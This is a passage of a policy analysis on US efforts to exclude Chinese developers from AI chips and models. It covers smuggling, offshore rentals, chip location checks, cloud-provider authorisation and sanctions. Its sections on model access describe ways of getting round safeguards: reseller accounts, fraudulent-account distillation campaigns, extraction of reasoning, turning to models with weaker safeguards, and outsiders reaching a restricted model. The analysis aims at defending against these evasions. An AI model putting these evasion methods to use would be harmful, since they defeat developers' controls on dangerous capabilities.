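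In early December 2026, it was too soon to measure how many rentals had ended, because the 90-day transition for existing tenants was still running.

### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's figure for domestic chips. By ChinaTalk's count, China had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, each equivalent to about a third of an H100, and 650,000 of the newer 910C, each equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100. The rest came from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies.

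Huawei's chip output is growing from a low base. Epoch AI reports that Huawei made about 200,000 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese customers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips. The Journal reports that Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far short of demand. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would provide about 576,000 H100e, a little over half the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China rents abroad.

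Analysts disagree about how fast China's AI chip production can grow. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. But a die is only the bare silicon, and an AI chip also needs fast memory. Epoch AI concludes that even if Chinese memory makers meet their targets and Huawei delivers its planned chips, the gap with Nvidia won't close this decade. Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked layers of logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a comparable design on a more advanced manufacturing process.

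The remote-access rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have them made at foundries abroad, according to National Law Review. China will therefore depend more on its own factories for AI chips, and export controls prevent those factories from buying the best equipment.

### What exclusion achieves when it leaks

Chinese developers have obtained millions of H100 equivalents, so exclusion has failed by the strictest standard. BIS sets a lower standard in its new rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as aiming to "undermine the ability" of restricted companies to train advanced models. A control that lets some chips through can still do that by making compute more expensive, slower to obtain and harder to assemble in one place.

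Epoch AI lists three deals in which Chinese buyers paid close to $50,000 a chip: $103 million for about 2,000 chips, $120 million for 2,400 and $230 million for 4,800. The original prices in two of the deals were about $25,000 and $37,500 a chip, so buyers paid between 28% and 106% more. At those prices, a cluster of 10,000 smuggled chips costs an extra $125 million to $250 million. That might deter a small company, but Alibaba or a military laboratory could afford it. The premium is also a useful measure of enforcement, because it should rise when smuggled chips become scarcer relative to demand.

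Smuggling helps inference more than frontier training, because companies can serve finished models on small batches of chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on about 32,500 H100s. It would take about four years on 2,000, the size of one order that a Chinese seller described to the New York Times. The Journal reports that China still has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, though insiders consider them far too few to meet demand for training. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

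If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute and couldn't replace it, the same work would take 56% longer on what remained, based on ChinaTalk's median estimates. Across ChinaTalk's range for rented compute, with other sources of compute held at their medians, the work would take from about a third longer to twice as long. The real effect of the remote-access rule should be smaller, because BIS may approve some leases, the rule doesn't cover rentals inside the United States, and China's domestic production is growing.

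There is some direct evidence of delay. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of compute shortages. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and DeepSeek restricted its chatbot from mid-November to free up compute for training. Export controls can't explain all of these shortages, since a popular new model can exhaust a company's chips in any country. DeepSeek's restrictions also began too early for the remote-access rule to explain them fully. Still, a company that could buy Nvidia's best chips freely could relieve a shortage more easily.

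A delay is most valuable if people use the time, for instance to patch software, as with the head start that restricting models gives defenders. Policymakers also have to weigh the delay against the possibility that exclusion makes China self-sufficient sooner.

### Does exclusion speed up substitution?

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, argues that export controls can lead foreign companies to replace American technology. In 1998, Congress, with his vote, put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost business. He sees the same happening with AI chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute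 Landscape* likewise observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as US controls tightened, and that developers were adapting their models to those chips.

The timing fits, but there are other explanations for Huawei's growth. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025, so it created part of Huawei's market itself. Xi Jinping had also made domestic chips a national security priority. If China would have built up Huawei anyway, selling China more Nvidia chips would only have supported its AI companies in the meantime.

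The satellite comparison also leaves out manufacturing. Foreign satellite makers could build what their customers wanted once they had the orders. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, because its supply of advanced chips and memory is limited. Another ByteDance order would give Huawei more money for research but wouldn't produce many more chips next year. The controls on chips therefore depend on the controls on chipmaking equipment, because without the equipment controls, orders from excluded customers would give Huawei the reason and the means to expand.

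The argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips improve the software for them, which benefits later customers, even those who could have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main model, V5, on Ascend chips. If V5 turns out well, that would be good evidence that Chinese chips can handle frontier training, though not that Huawei can make enough of them. Offshore rental used to reduce this pressure by letting Chinese labs stay with Nvidia, so the new rule probably pushes them towards Huawei harder than the earlier controls did. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could speed up China's chip development but expects that "it is going to take a while". On this evidence, exclusion gains several years but leads to a stronger competitor afterwards.

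### Checking where chips are

The main proposal for reducing smuggling is to check that exported chips stay where the buyer said they would be. One method measures the round-trip time of a signal between a chip and a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, and return. Inspectors can use slow or missing responses to decide which chips to check, but these don't prove smuggling, because networks have delays and operators switch chips off.

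The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks of this kind, though not necessarily this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that operators who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is serious because prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived auditors.

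The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which supports Foster's account. US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

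Location checks would help with only one of the five sources. They could have shown early whether chips were missing from Megaspeed's data centres. But they can't detect a banned customer who rents chips, because those chips are where they are supposed to be, and they wouldn't recover chips already in China.

No US law required location verification in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). House leaders of both parties supported including chip restrictions in the final text. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the measures, and quoted the head of an advocacy group who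 gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing.

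## How far exclusion from models can be enforced

An excluded company needs physical chips to train a frontier model, but it can reach a finished one over the internet. If a developer refuses to sell it an ability, it can use the model through someone else's access, train its own model on the answers (distillation), steal the weights, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Using one route can make another easier. Resellers' accounts supply answers for distillation, and a company that has distilled a model may publish the new model's weights, which others can then use without an account.

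### Someone else's access

Resellers open accounts with a developer and sell access to people the developer doesn't serve. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched published research code for these unofficial services. They found 17, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, all from two leading 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one unofficial service. The study covers academics who share their code, so it doesn't measure the whole trade.

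Buyers often didn't get what they paid for. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a method that identifies a model by its answers. Eleven failed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the seller substituted another model, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote.

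Other resellers do deliver the real model, and on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. An identity check on the account holder would have revealed nothing about that customer.

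Outsiders have also gained access to a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that leaked information helped the group find the model. The group reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

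Anthropic had selected its launch partners by name, but that selection did not cover the contractor's staff, who were a weak point. In such cases the intruders never hold the weights, and the developer can close their access once it notices them. Until then, they can use a model that the developer considers too dangerous for general release.

### The distillation disclosures

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

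In a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around access restrictions through third-party services that hid where requests came from, and of writing code to collect the answers, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

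In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The table gives its figures from both disclosures.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer sought or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other models' answers |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
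| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and trained on some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Much the same, for some users of coding tools |
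| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, and cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection. At the July rate, DeepSeek passed its February count in about four hours, which suggests either that its activity had grown very fast or that Anthropic had missed a lot of it earlier.

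All these numbers come from Anthropic. It says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China.

Three US security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and dates the start of the activity to late 2024 or earlier. China's Commerce Ministry replied that such accusations have "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot declined to comment.

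After Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. He is right that the whole industry uses distillation, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

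### What distillation transfers

In January 2025, DeepSeek published one of the clearest tests of distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on a US mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, the model solved 47.0%. Distillation closed most of the gap with R1 and cost much less than training by trial and error.

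The student did less well than R1 on difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% against 71.5%. A smaller student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9% of the competition problems after training on the same examples. Distillation can teach a model how to work through a problem, but the student still needs enough capacity and background knowledge to use the method.

R1's full written reasoning was available for this experiment. Users of commercial APIs often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, which is why several of the campaigns Anthropic describes tried to extract the full version.

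Toner explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training but can't copy a whole model. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 useful tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens. That is roughly 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3, so a developer training a similar model would have to get the rest of its data elsewhere.

Training a model of V3's size on those 151 billion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could do that in about 31 hours. A compute threshold therefore does little to stop a company that already has a good base model from training it on answers from someone else's model. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. That argument holds for training the base model, and for further training in which the student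 attempts many tasks and learns from the results.

The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Its developer doesn't get the teacher's classifiers, and a student trained only on useful answers doesn't learn to refuse. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distilling general reasoning made a student better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. If outside researchers confirm this, the teacher's developer can't prevent the transfer of dangerous capabilities by blocking only dangerous questions.

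How much of China's progress depends on distillation is harder to establish. The three agencies call it the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner, who has studied US–China competition in AI for years, thinks it is probably not the main reason they can follow American developers so quickly, and says that public information doesn't settle how much it contributes. The volume of exchanges shows that companies valued the answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them. The White House took a middle position in a memo of 23 April, which said that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities but let foreign companies sell similar products for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

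### Can developers stop it?

Some campaigns are easy to spot. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists use without idle periods as a warning sign. By contrast, Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, fewer than six per account per day. Many honest customers send more. To find such a campaign, the developer has to link the accounts to each other.

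Bans reduce the number of exchanges, but a partial reduction may not help much. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic also found that Zhipu had used just 273 accounts to send 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a system it had built to collect reasoning. The number of exchanges is close to the number of examples DeepSeek used in its 2025 experiment, although DeepSeek had selected its examples carefully. Blocking 90% of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would still have let through 15 million.

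Anthropic had more success protecting a particular ability. It says Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Safeguards on one model therefore can't keep a company from collecting an ability if a comparable model with weaker safeguards provides it.

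By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the public. It might have missed some, but the finding is plausible because distillation requires many answers from the model, and collecting them unnoticed is harder when few accounts have access. Restricting a model can therefore delay copying as well as direct use.

Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest varying responses, limiting how much reasoning they contain, and moving suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against a distiller, who would otherwise switch accounts. But a company flagged by mistake would keep paying for a worse model without knowing there was anything to appeal. Developers should keep silent downgrades short unless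 a reviewer confirms the suspicion.

Sharing evidence would help identify networks that use several companies' models. Toner says American developers already share some information about distillation, but that their lawyers limit this because of competition law. She recommends clearer guidance from the Justice Department and warns that measures aimed only at distillation could draw resources away from detecting cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will deter Chinese laboratories. The companies accused in February had reason to expect further scrutiny, but according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek went on to collect far more data.

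### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, without needing the research team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner says it takes to train one. The developer can't revoke the thief's access afterwards. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it difficult but not impossible to copy unnoticed.

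The thefts Toner lists involved other secrets. In 2023, an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In January 2026, a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, became the first person convicted of economic espionage involving AI, after taking confidential files that mostly concerned Google's AI chips. In the spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. According to Fortune, information from Mercor also helped the group that gained access to Mythos Preview.

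Theft would probably spread a model less widely than publication does. A government that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them secret, so access controls could still keep the model from criminals. If the thief published the weights, the controls would no longer exclude anyone.

### Waiting for an open-weight model

A barred user who can't manage any of this can wait for open-weight models to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

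On these estimates, if a developer first restricts a cyber ability in April, an open-weight model would offer the same ability between about August and November. The restriction only delays attackers' access, so its value depends on what defenders do in those four to seven months.

Project Glasswing gives some idea of the amounts. The roughly 9,300 patches that developers released in its first six months come to about 1,550 a month. If *r* is the number of patches per month, *L* the lag in months and *d* the time users take to install a patch, then:

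patches installed in time = r × (L − d)

Assuming patches take two months to install, a four-month lag gives 1,550 × 2 = 3,100 useful patches, and a seven-month lag gives 1,550 × 5 = 7,750. The longer lag is less than twice as long but produces two and a half times as many useful patches, because installation takes up two months of either lag. Doubling the patching rate during a four-month lag would add as many useful patches as extending the lag by two months. A developer that restricts a model but does nothing to help people write and install patches therefore wastes much of the time it gains.

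These estimates would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, though they don't establish that one appeared. In June, Anthropic forecast a later date, between December 2026 and June 2027. A particular ability can take much longer to copy than the average lag suggests, and Anthropic may overestimate its lead. Restricting access may also add to the delay, because open-weight developers can distil generally available models but have little chance to distil a restricted one.

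The window also differs between actors. A state intelligence service can try to steal a restricted model, and a large company can distil it. A small criminal group with no access to the model may have no realistic opportunity until an open-weight model with similar capabilities is released.

### Do benchmarks make the lag look too short?

Open-weight models may be further behind than their test scores suggest. According to ASIS International, the White House warned in its memo that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. A developer that trains a model on tasks resembling the test will raise its score more than its general ability. Anthropic says that Zhipu, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and used an American model to solve them. Training like this could raise scores on cyber tests in particular.

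If Moonshot passed some requests to Claude, as alleged, an evaluator who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service could have been measuring Claude without knowing it. Evaluators can avoid this by downloading Kimi's weights and running the model themselves.

If open-weight models lag further behind closed ones than public tests suggest, restricting access to the closed models is more useful. A matching score on a public test is then weaker grounds for lifting a restriction. Before lifting one, a developer should check whether the open-weight model can carry out the whole dangerous task.

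The lag may also be shorter for attackers than the scores suggest. An attacker who only wants to find software flaws doesn't need a model that also writes good legal advice. Users can improve open-weight models after release. These models also lack enforceable safeguards, whereas the default classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every attempt in Anthropic's cyber test. A weaker model that attempts the task is more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that blocks it, so the relevant comparison for misuse is between an open model without safeguards and the best closed model the attacker can actually use.

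### Once open models have caught up

Critics can argue that restricting an ability that everyone will have within months burdens honest users without any benefit. For software, the best reply is that the flaws defenders patch before then stay fixed. The developer can meanwhile restrict its next model, so defenders with access stay several months ahead.

That lead is useful only if defenders can fix flaws about as fast as they find them. In October, Glasswing's backlog was so large that an attacker with a model from the previous spring could still find many flaws that defenders knew about but hadn't fixed. Another few months of restricted access would then lengthen the list of known flaws without making systems much safer.

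The argument is weaker still for biology, where health authorities can't protect a population against a new pathogen in four months. A short delay reduces the danger only if they use it for something specific, such as improving the screening of DNA orders.

Once an open-weight model has actually caught up, keeping the old restriction has little benefit. A determined attacker can download the open model, while an independent researcher who obeys the rules still has to apply for access or work with a weaker tool. The hosted model may remain cheaper and easier to use, which justifies some monitoring. But the developer should relax its eligibility criteria for that ability and reserve the strict ones for abilities that open-weight models still lack.

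## When the gated party is a global cloud provider

Amazon, Microsoft and Google carry out many of the checks that decide who can rent chips or use a restricted model, and they also need permission to install those chips in many countries. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put their shares of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the largest American cloud companies and Meta together held more than 60%. A regulator can refuse chips to a small operator in Johor without much disruption to anyone else, but refusing them to Microsoft would affect hospitals, banks and probably the regulator's own government.

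### Buyer, gatekeeper, reseller and rival

Suppose Amazon installs servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It has to comply with US export rules as the buyer of the chips, and it also operates them, deciding who rents them and watching for forbidden use. Amazon resells models from Anthropic and other developers through its Bedrock service, while competing with them through its own Nova models. By the end of 2024, it had pledged to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic.

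Microsoft and Google have similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Google develops Gemini and also sells Claude through its cloud. It owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents that the New York Times reported on in March 2025.

A cloud provider that enforces access rules may also compete with the developers it hosts or own part of them, which makes its enforcement decisions hard to trust. A provider that pauses a competitor's training run may have found a real breach, or it may want to delay a rival. If it overlooks a breach by a developer it partly owns, it protects its investment. The usage records that a regulator wants from the provider also give it useful information about competitors, such as when one began a large training run. An outside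 auditor would have to review the provider's decisions to find out whether it treats partners and rivals alike.

All three also design their own AI chips. Under the remote-access rule, a chip seller must ask a data centre's operator about its customers before shipping. When Google sends its own chips to its own data centre, the seller and the operator belong to the same group, so no independent company asks these questions.

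The rule's threshold is also harder to apply to a global provider. BIS adds up the compute that restricted-country companies receive across linked data centres, even if the links are only digital. A global provider's customers can copy data and shift work between continents. If BIS counts that as a link, the provider would have to add up restricted-country customers' use everywhere outside the United States, and would pass the threshold once they used 758 H100s in total. The provider could reply that it builds its regions to run independently, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to apply and advises companies to document their method.

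### Three designs for authorising a provider

A provider that opens data centres every month can't easily wait for a licence for each shipment. BIS has tried three ways of approving providers in advance.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set national quotas. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that it also dictated where buyers could deploy chips and how they had to secure them. A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories could apply for company-wide approval as a universal validated end user. Once approved, it could install chips abroad without a licence for each shipment. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the status as global and enduring.

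The status came with caps on location:

- at least 75% of the company's AI computing power had to stay in the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% could go to any one country outside that group; and
- an American company had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

A company with two million H100s could therefore have placed up to 500,000 outside the allied group, including up to 140,000 in Malaysia, almost three times the basic national quota of about 50,000 chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for validated end users didn't count against that quota. The company that owned the chips had to apply for this status and meet standards for its ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity.

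A percentage cap ties growth abroad to growth at home. A company already at the 7% limit in Malaysia would need about 133,000 new chips elsewhere before it could add 10,000 there. This would have helped the United States keep most of the hardware, but it would also have favoured the largest companies. A cloud provider with 100,000 chips could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia, however good its security. A company could also raise its limit abroad by overstating its total, for instance by counting machines it no longer used. The cap limits only where chips are located, so controlling who rents them requires separate customer checks.

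The caps were never tested, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before the 120-day compliance period ended. Holland & Knight reports that the remote-access rule formally rescinded the earlier rule in November 2026, along with BIS's whole programme for validated data centres.

Under the remote-access rule, eligibility depends instead on where the recipient is headquartered. A shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs no licence under the new destination control if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must report each transaction to BIS, according to Katten by the first business day of the following month. There is no cap on how many chips an American company can install in these countries.

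BIS can check a provider's headquarters in company records and use the reports to add up what each provider has received. But the reports come from the exporter and describe products, so they don't show who rents the chips. They also don't prove that the chips are still in the data centre. To check that, BIS would have to compare the reports with a count on site, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

A foreign operator could try to qualify by moving its headquarters or finding an American parent. It would still have to follow the rule on tenants, because the data-centre control has no exception for American companies, according to WilmerHale. So Microsoft can import 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance.

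A global provider can lawfully avoid that limit by offering ByteDance 1,000 chips in Texas, where the rule doesn't apply. A local Malaysian operator lacks this option because it has no data centre there. The option follows from BIS's older view of cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion in 2014, and that the new rule narrows that position without fully overturning it.

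In the United Arab Emirates, BIS approves companies by name. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July, lets eight American companies and their subsidiaries receive advanced chips there without a licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies also qualify, but state-owned corporations and government contractors don't. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must become US companies or apply again.

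An exporter can check a list of names in minutes, and the government can remove one company without changing the rules for the others. But the rule doesn't explain why it includes these eight American companies and not, for example, Anthropic or a smaller cloud provider. The Commerce Secretary decides on new applications within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, which gives companies with good political contacts an advantage.

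The list also approves companies rather than sites, and BIS left the address column blank for both Emirati firms. A site-based licence would let an inspector compare a building's records with the chips inside it, but the provider would need a new approval each time it expanded or moved equipment.

The UAE list also leaves unclear whether tenants count as end users. The exemption applies only if "all end users" have approval. In November, BIS called a tenant with more than half of a data centre's compute the centre's primary "remote end user". If that meaning also applied in the UAE, an American provider could need approval for a Dubai bank to which it rented most of a data centre. BIS may have meant "end users" to include only the company that possesses the chips, but it would help if BIS said so.

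| What BIS approves | Easy to check | Easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company, with location caps | The share of chips in each country, if BIS can verify the total | An inflated total allows more chips abroad |
| An American headquarters, with reports | The recipient's headquarters and the chips shipped | A foreign operator can look for an American parent, and reports don't identify tenants |
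| Named companies | Whether the recipient is on the list | Companies can lobby for a place, and approval extends to subsidiaries |

Approving the largest providers by name seems best, if BIS publishes its criteria and adds site inspections. These companies are few and have long compliance records, and a problem in one country need not affect their approval elsewhere. The arrangements could change again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has commented on possibly restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

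### Why the threat of exclusion weakens

A provider that expects a regulator to back down has less to fear from exclusion. If the regulator would carry out the threat only with probability *q*, the expected penalty becomes:

p × (F + q × V)

In the earlier example, the chance of detection *p* was 5%, the fine *F* was $50 million, the access at stake *V* was worth $300 million, and the company could gain $10 million from the breach. With exclusion certain, the expected penalty was $17.5 million. If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the regulator will follow through, the penalty is:

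0.05 × ($50 million + 0.1 × $300 million) = $4 million

The breach is now profitable. To deter it at this detection rate, the chance of exclusion would have to be above 50%.

*q* is likely to be low for a global provider. Its customers would suffer for something they didn't do, and many couldn't move their systems for months. The US government is a customer too. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Washington also wants American companies to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and excluding one of them would leave business for foreign competitors. ZTE won relief within three months, although the American economy depended on it far less than it does on a global cloud provider.

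Size also has an opposite effect, because a larger company has more to lose. If access to new chips is worth $30 billion to a provider, a 0.5% chance of exclusion is an expected loss of $150 million, the same as a 50% chance of losing $300 million. A board that calculated this way would still be cautious. However, managers may treat a 0.5% chance as zero, particularly if no regulator has ever excluded a company like theirs. Larger companies can also gain more from a breach.

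### Partial sanctions

A regulator can make its threat more believable by choosing a penalty that causes less harm to others. The table keeps the 5% detection rate and $50 million fine, and adds one sanction at a time. The losses and probabilities are assumptions.

| Added sanction | Loss to the provider | Chance that the regulator imposes it | Total expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | $300 million | 10% | $4.0 million |
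| Suspension in one region | $60 million | 60% | $4.3 million |
| One-year cap on growth | $150 million | 50% | $6.3 million |
| Outside monitor | $20 million | 90% | $3.4 million |

None of these deters a $10 million breach, even when the threat is credible, because the fine and all three partial sanctions together come to only about $9 million.

A regional suspension could stop new chip shipments to a provider's sites in one country while its existing machines kept running. BIS can already do this by removing the provider from the UAE list or sending it an "is informed" letter requiring licences for particular destinations. A suspension suits a breach by a local subsidiary, but a global provider can move some of the lost business to a neighbouring country. The regulator would need to watch for that and perhaps widen the suspension.

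A cap on growth affects the whole company but protects current customers. The US Federal Reserve imposed one on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't requested. The bank could not grow beyond the assets it held at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until the Fed was satisfied with its controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. A similar cap on a cloud provider's AI chips could be a severe penalty. If rivals of equal size doubled their compute in a year, the capped provider would end the year at half their size. However, its customers might not find enough capacity elsewhere, and developers that rely on it would be delayed too.

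The table understates the value of an outside monitor because the calculation leaves out its main purpose, which is to make later breaches more likely to be caught by checking customer records. If a monitor tripled the detection rate to 15%, the expected penalty for a later breach would be 0.15 × $68 million = $10.2 million, just enough to make the breach unprofitable. The US Justice Department required an independent monitor at HSBC in 2012, when it deferred prosecution for money laundering and sanctions offences, knowing that criminal charges could endanger the bank. Monitors can be expensive, though, and a company may learn to satisfy its monitor without becoming more careful.

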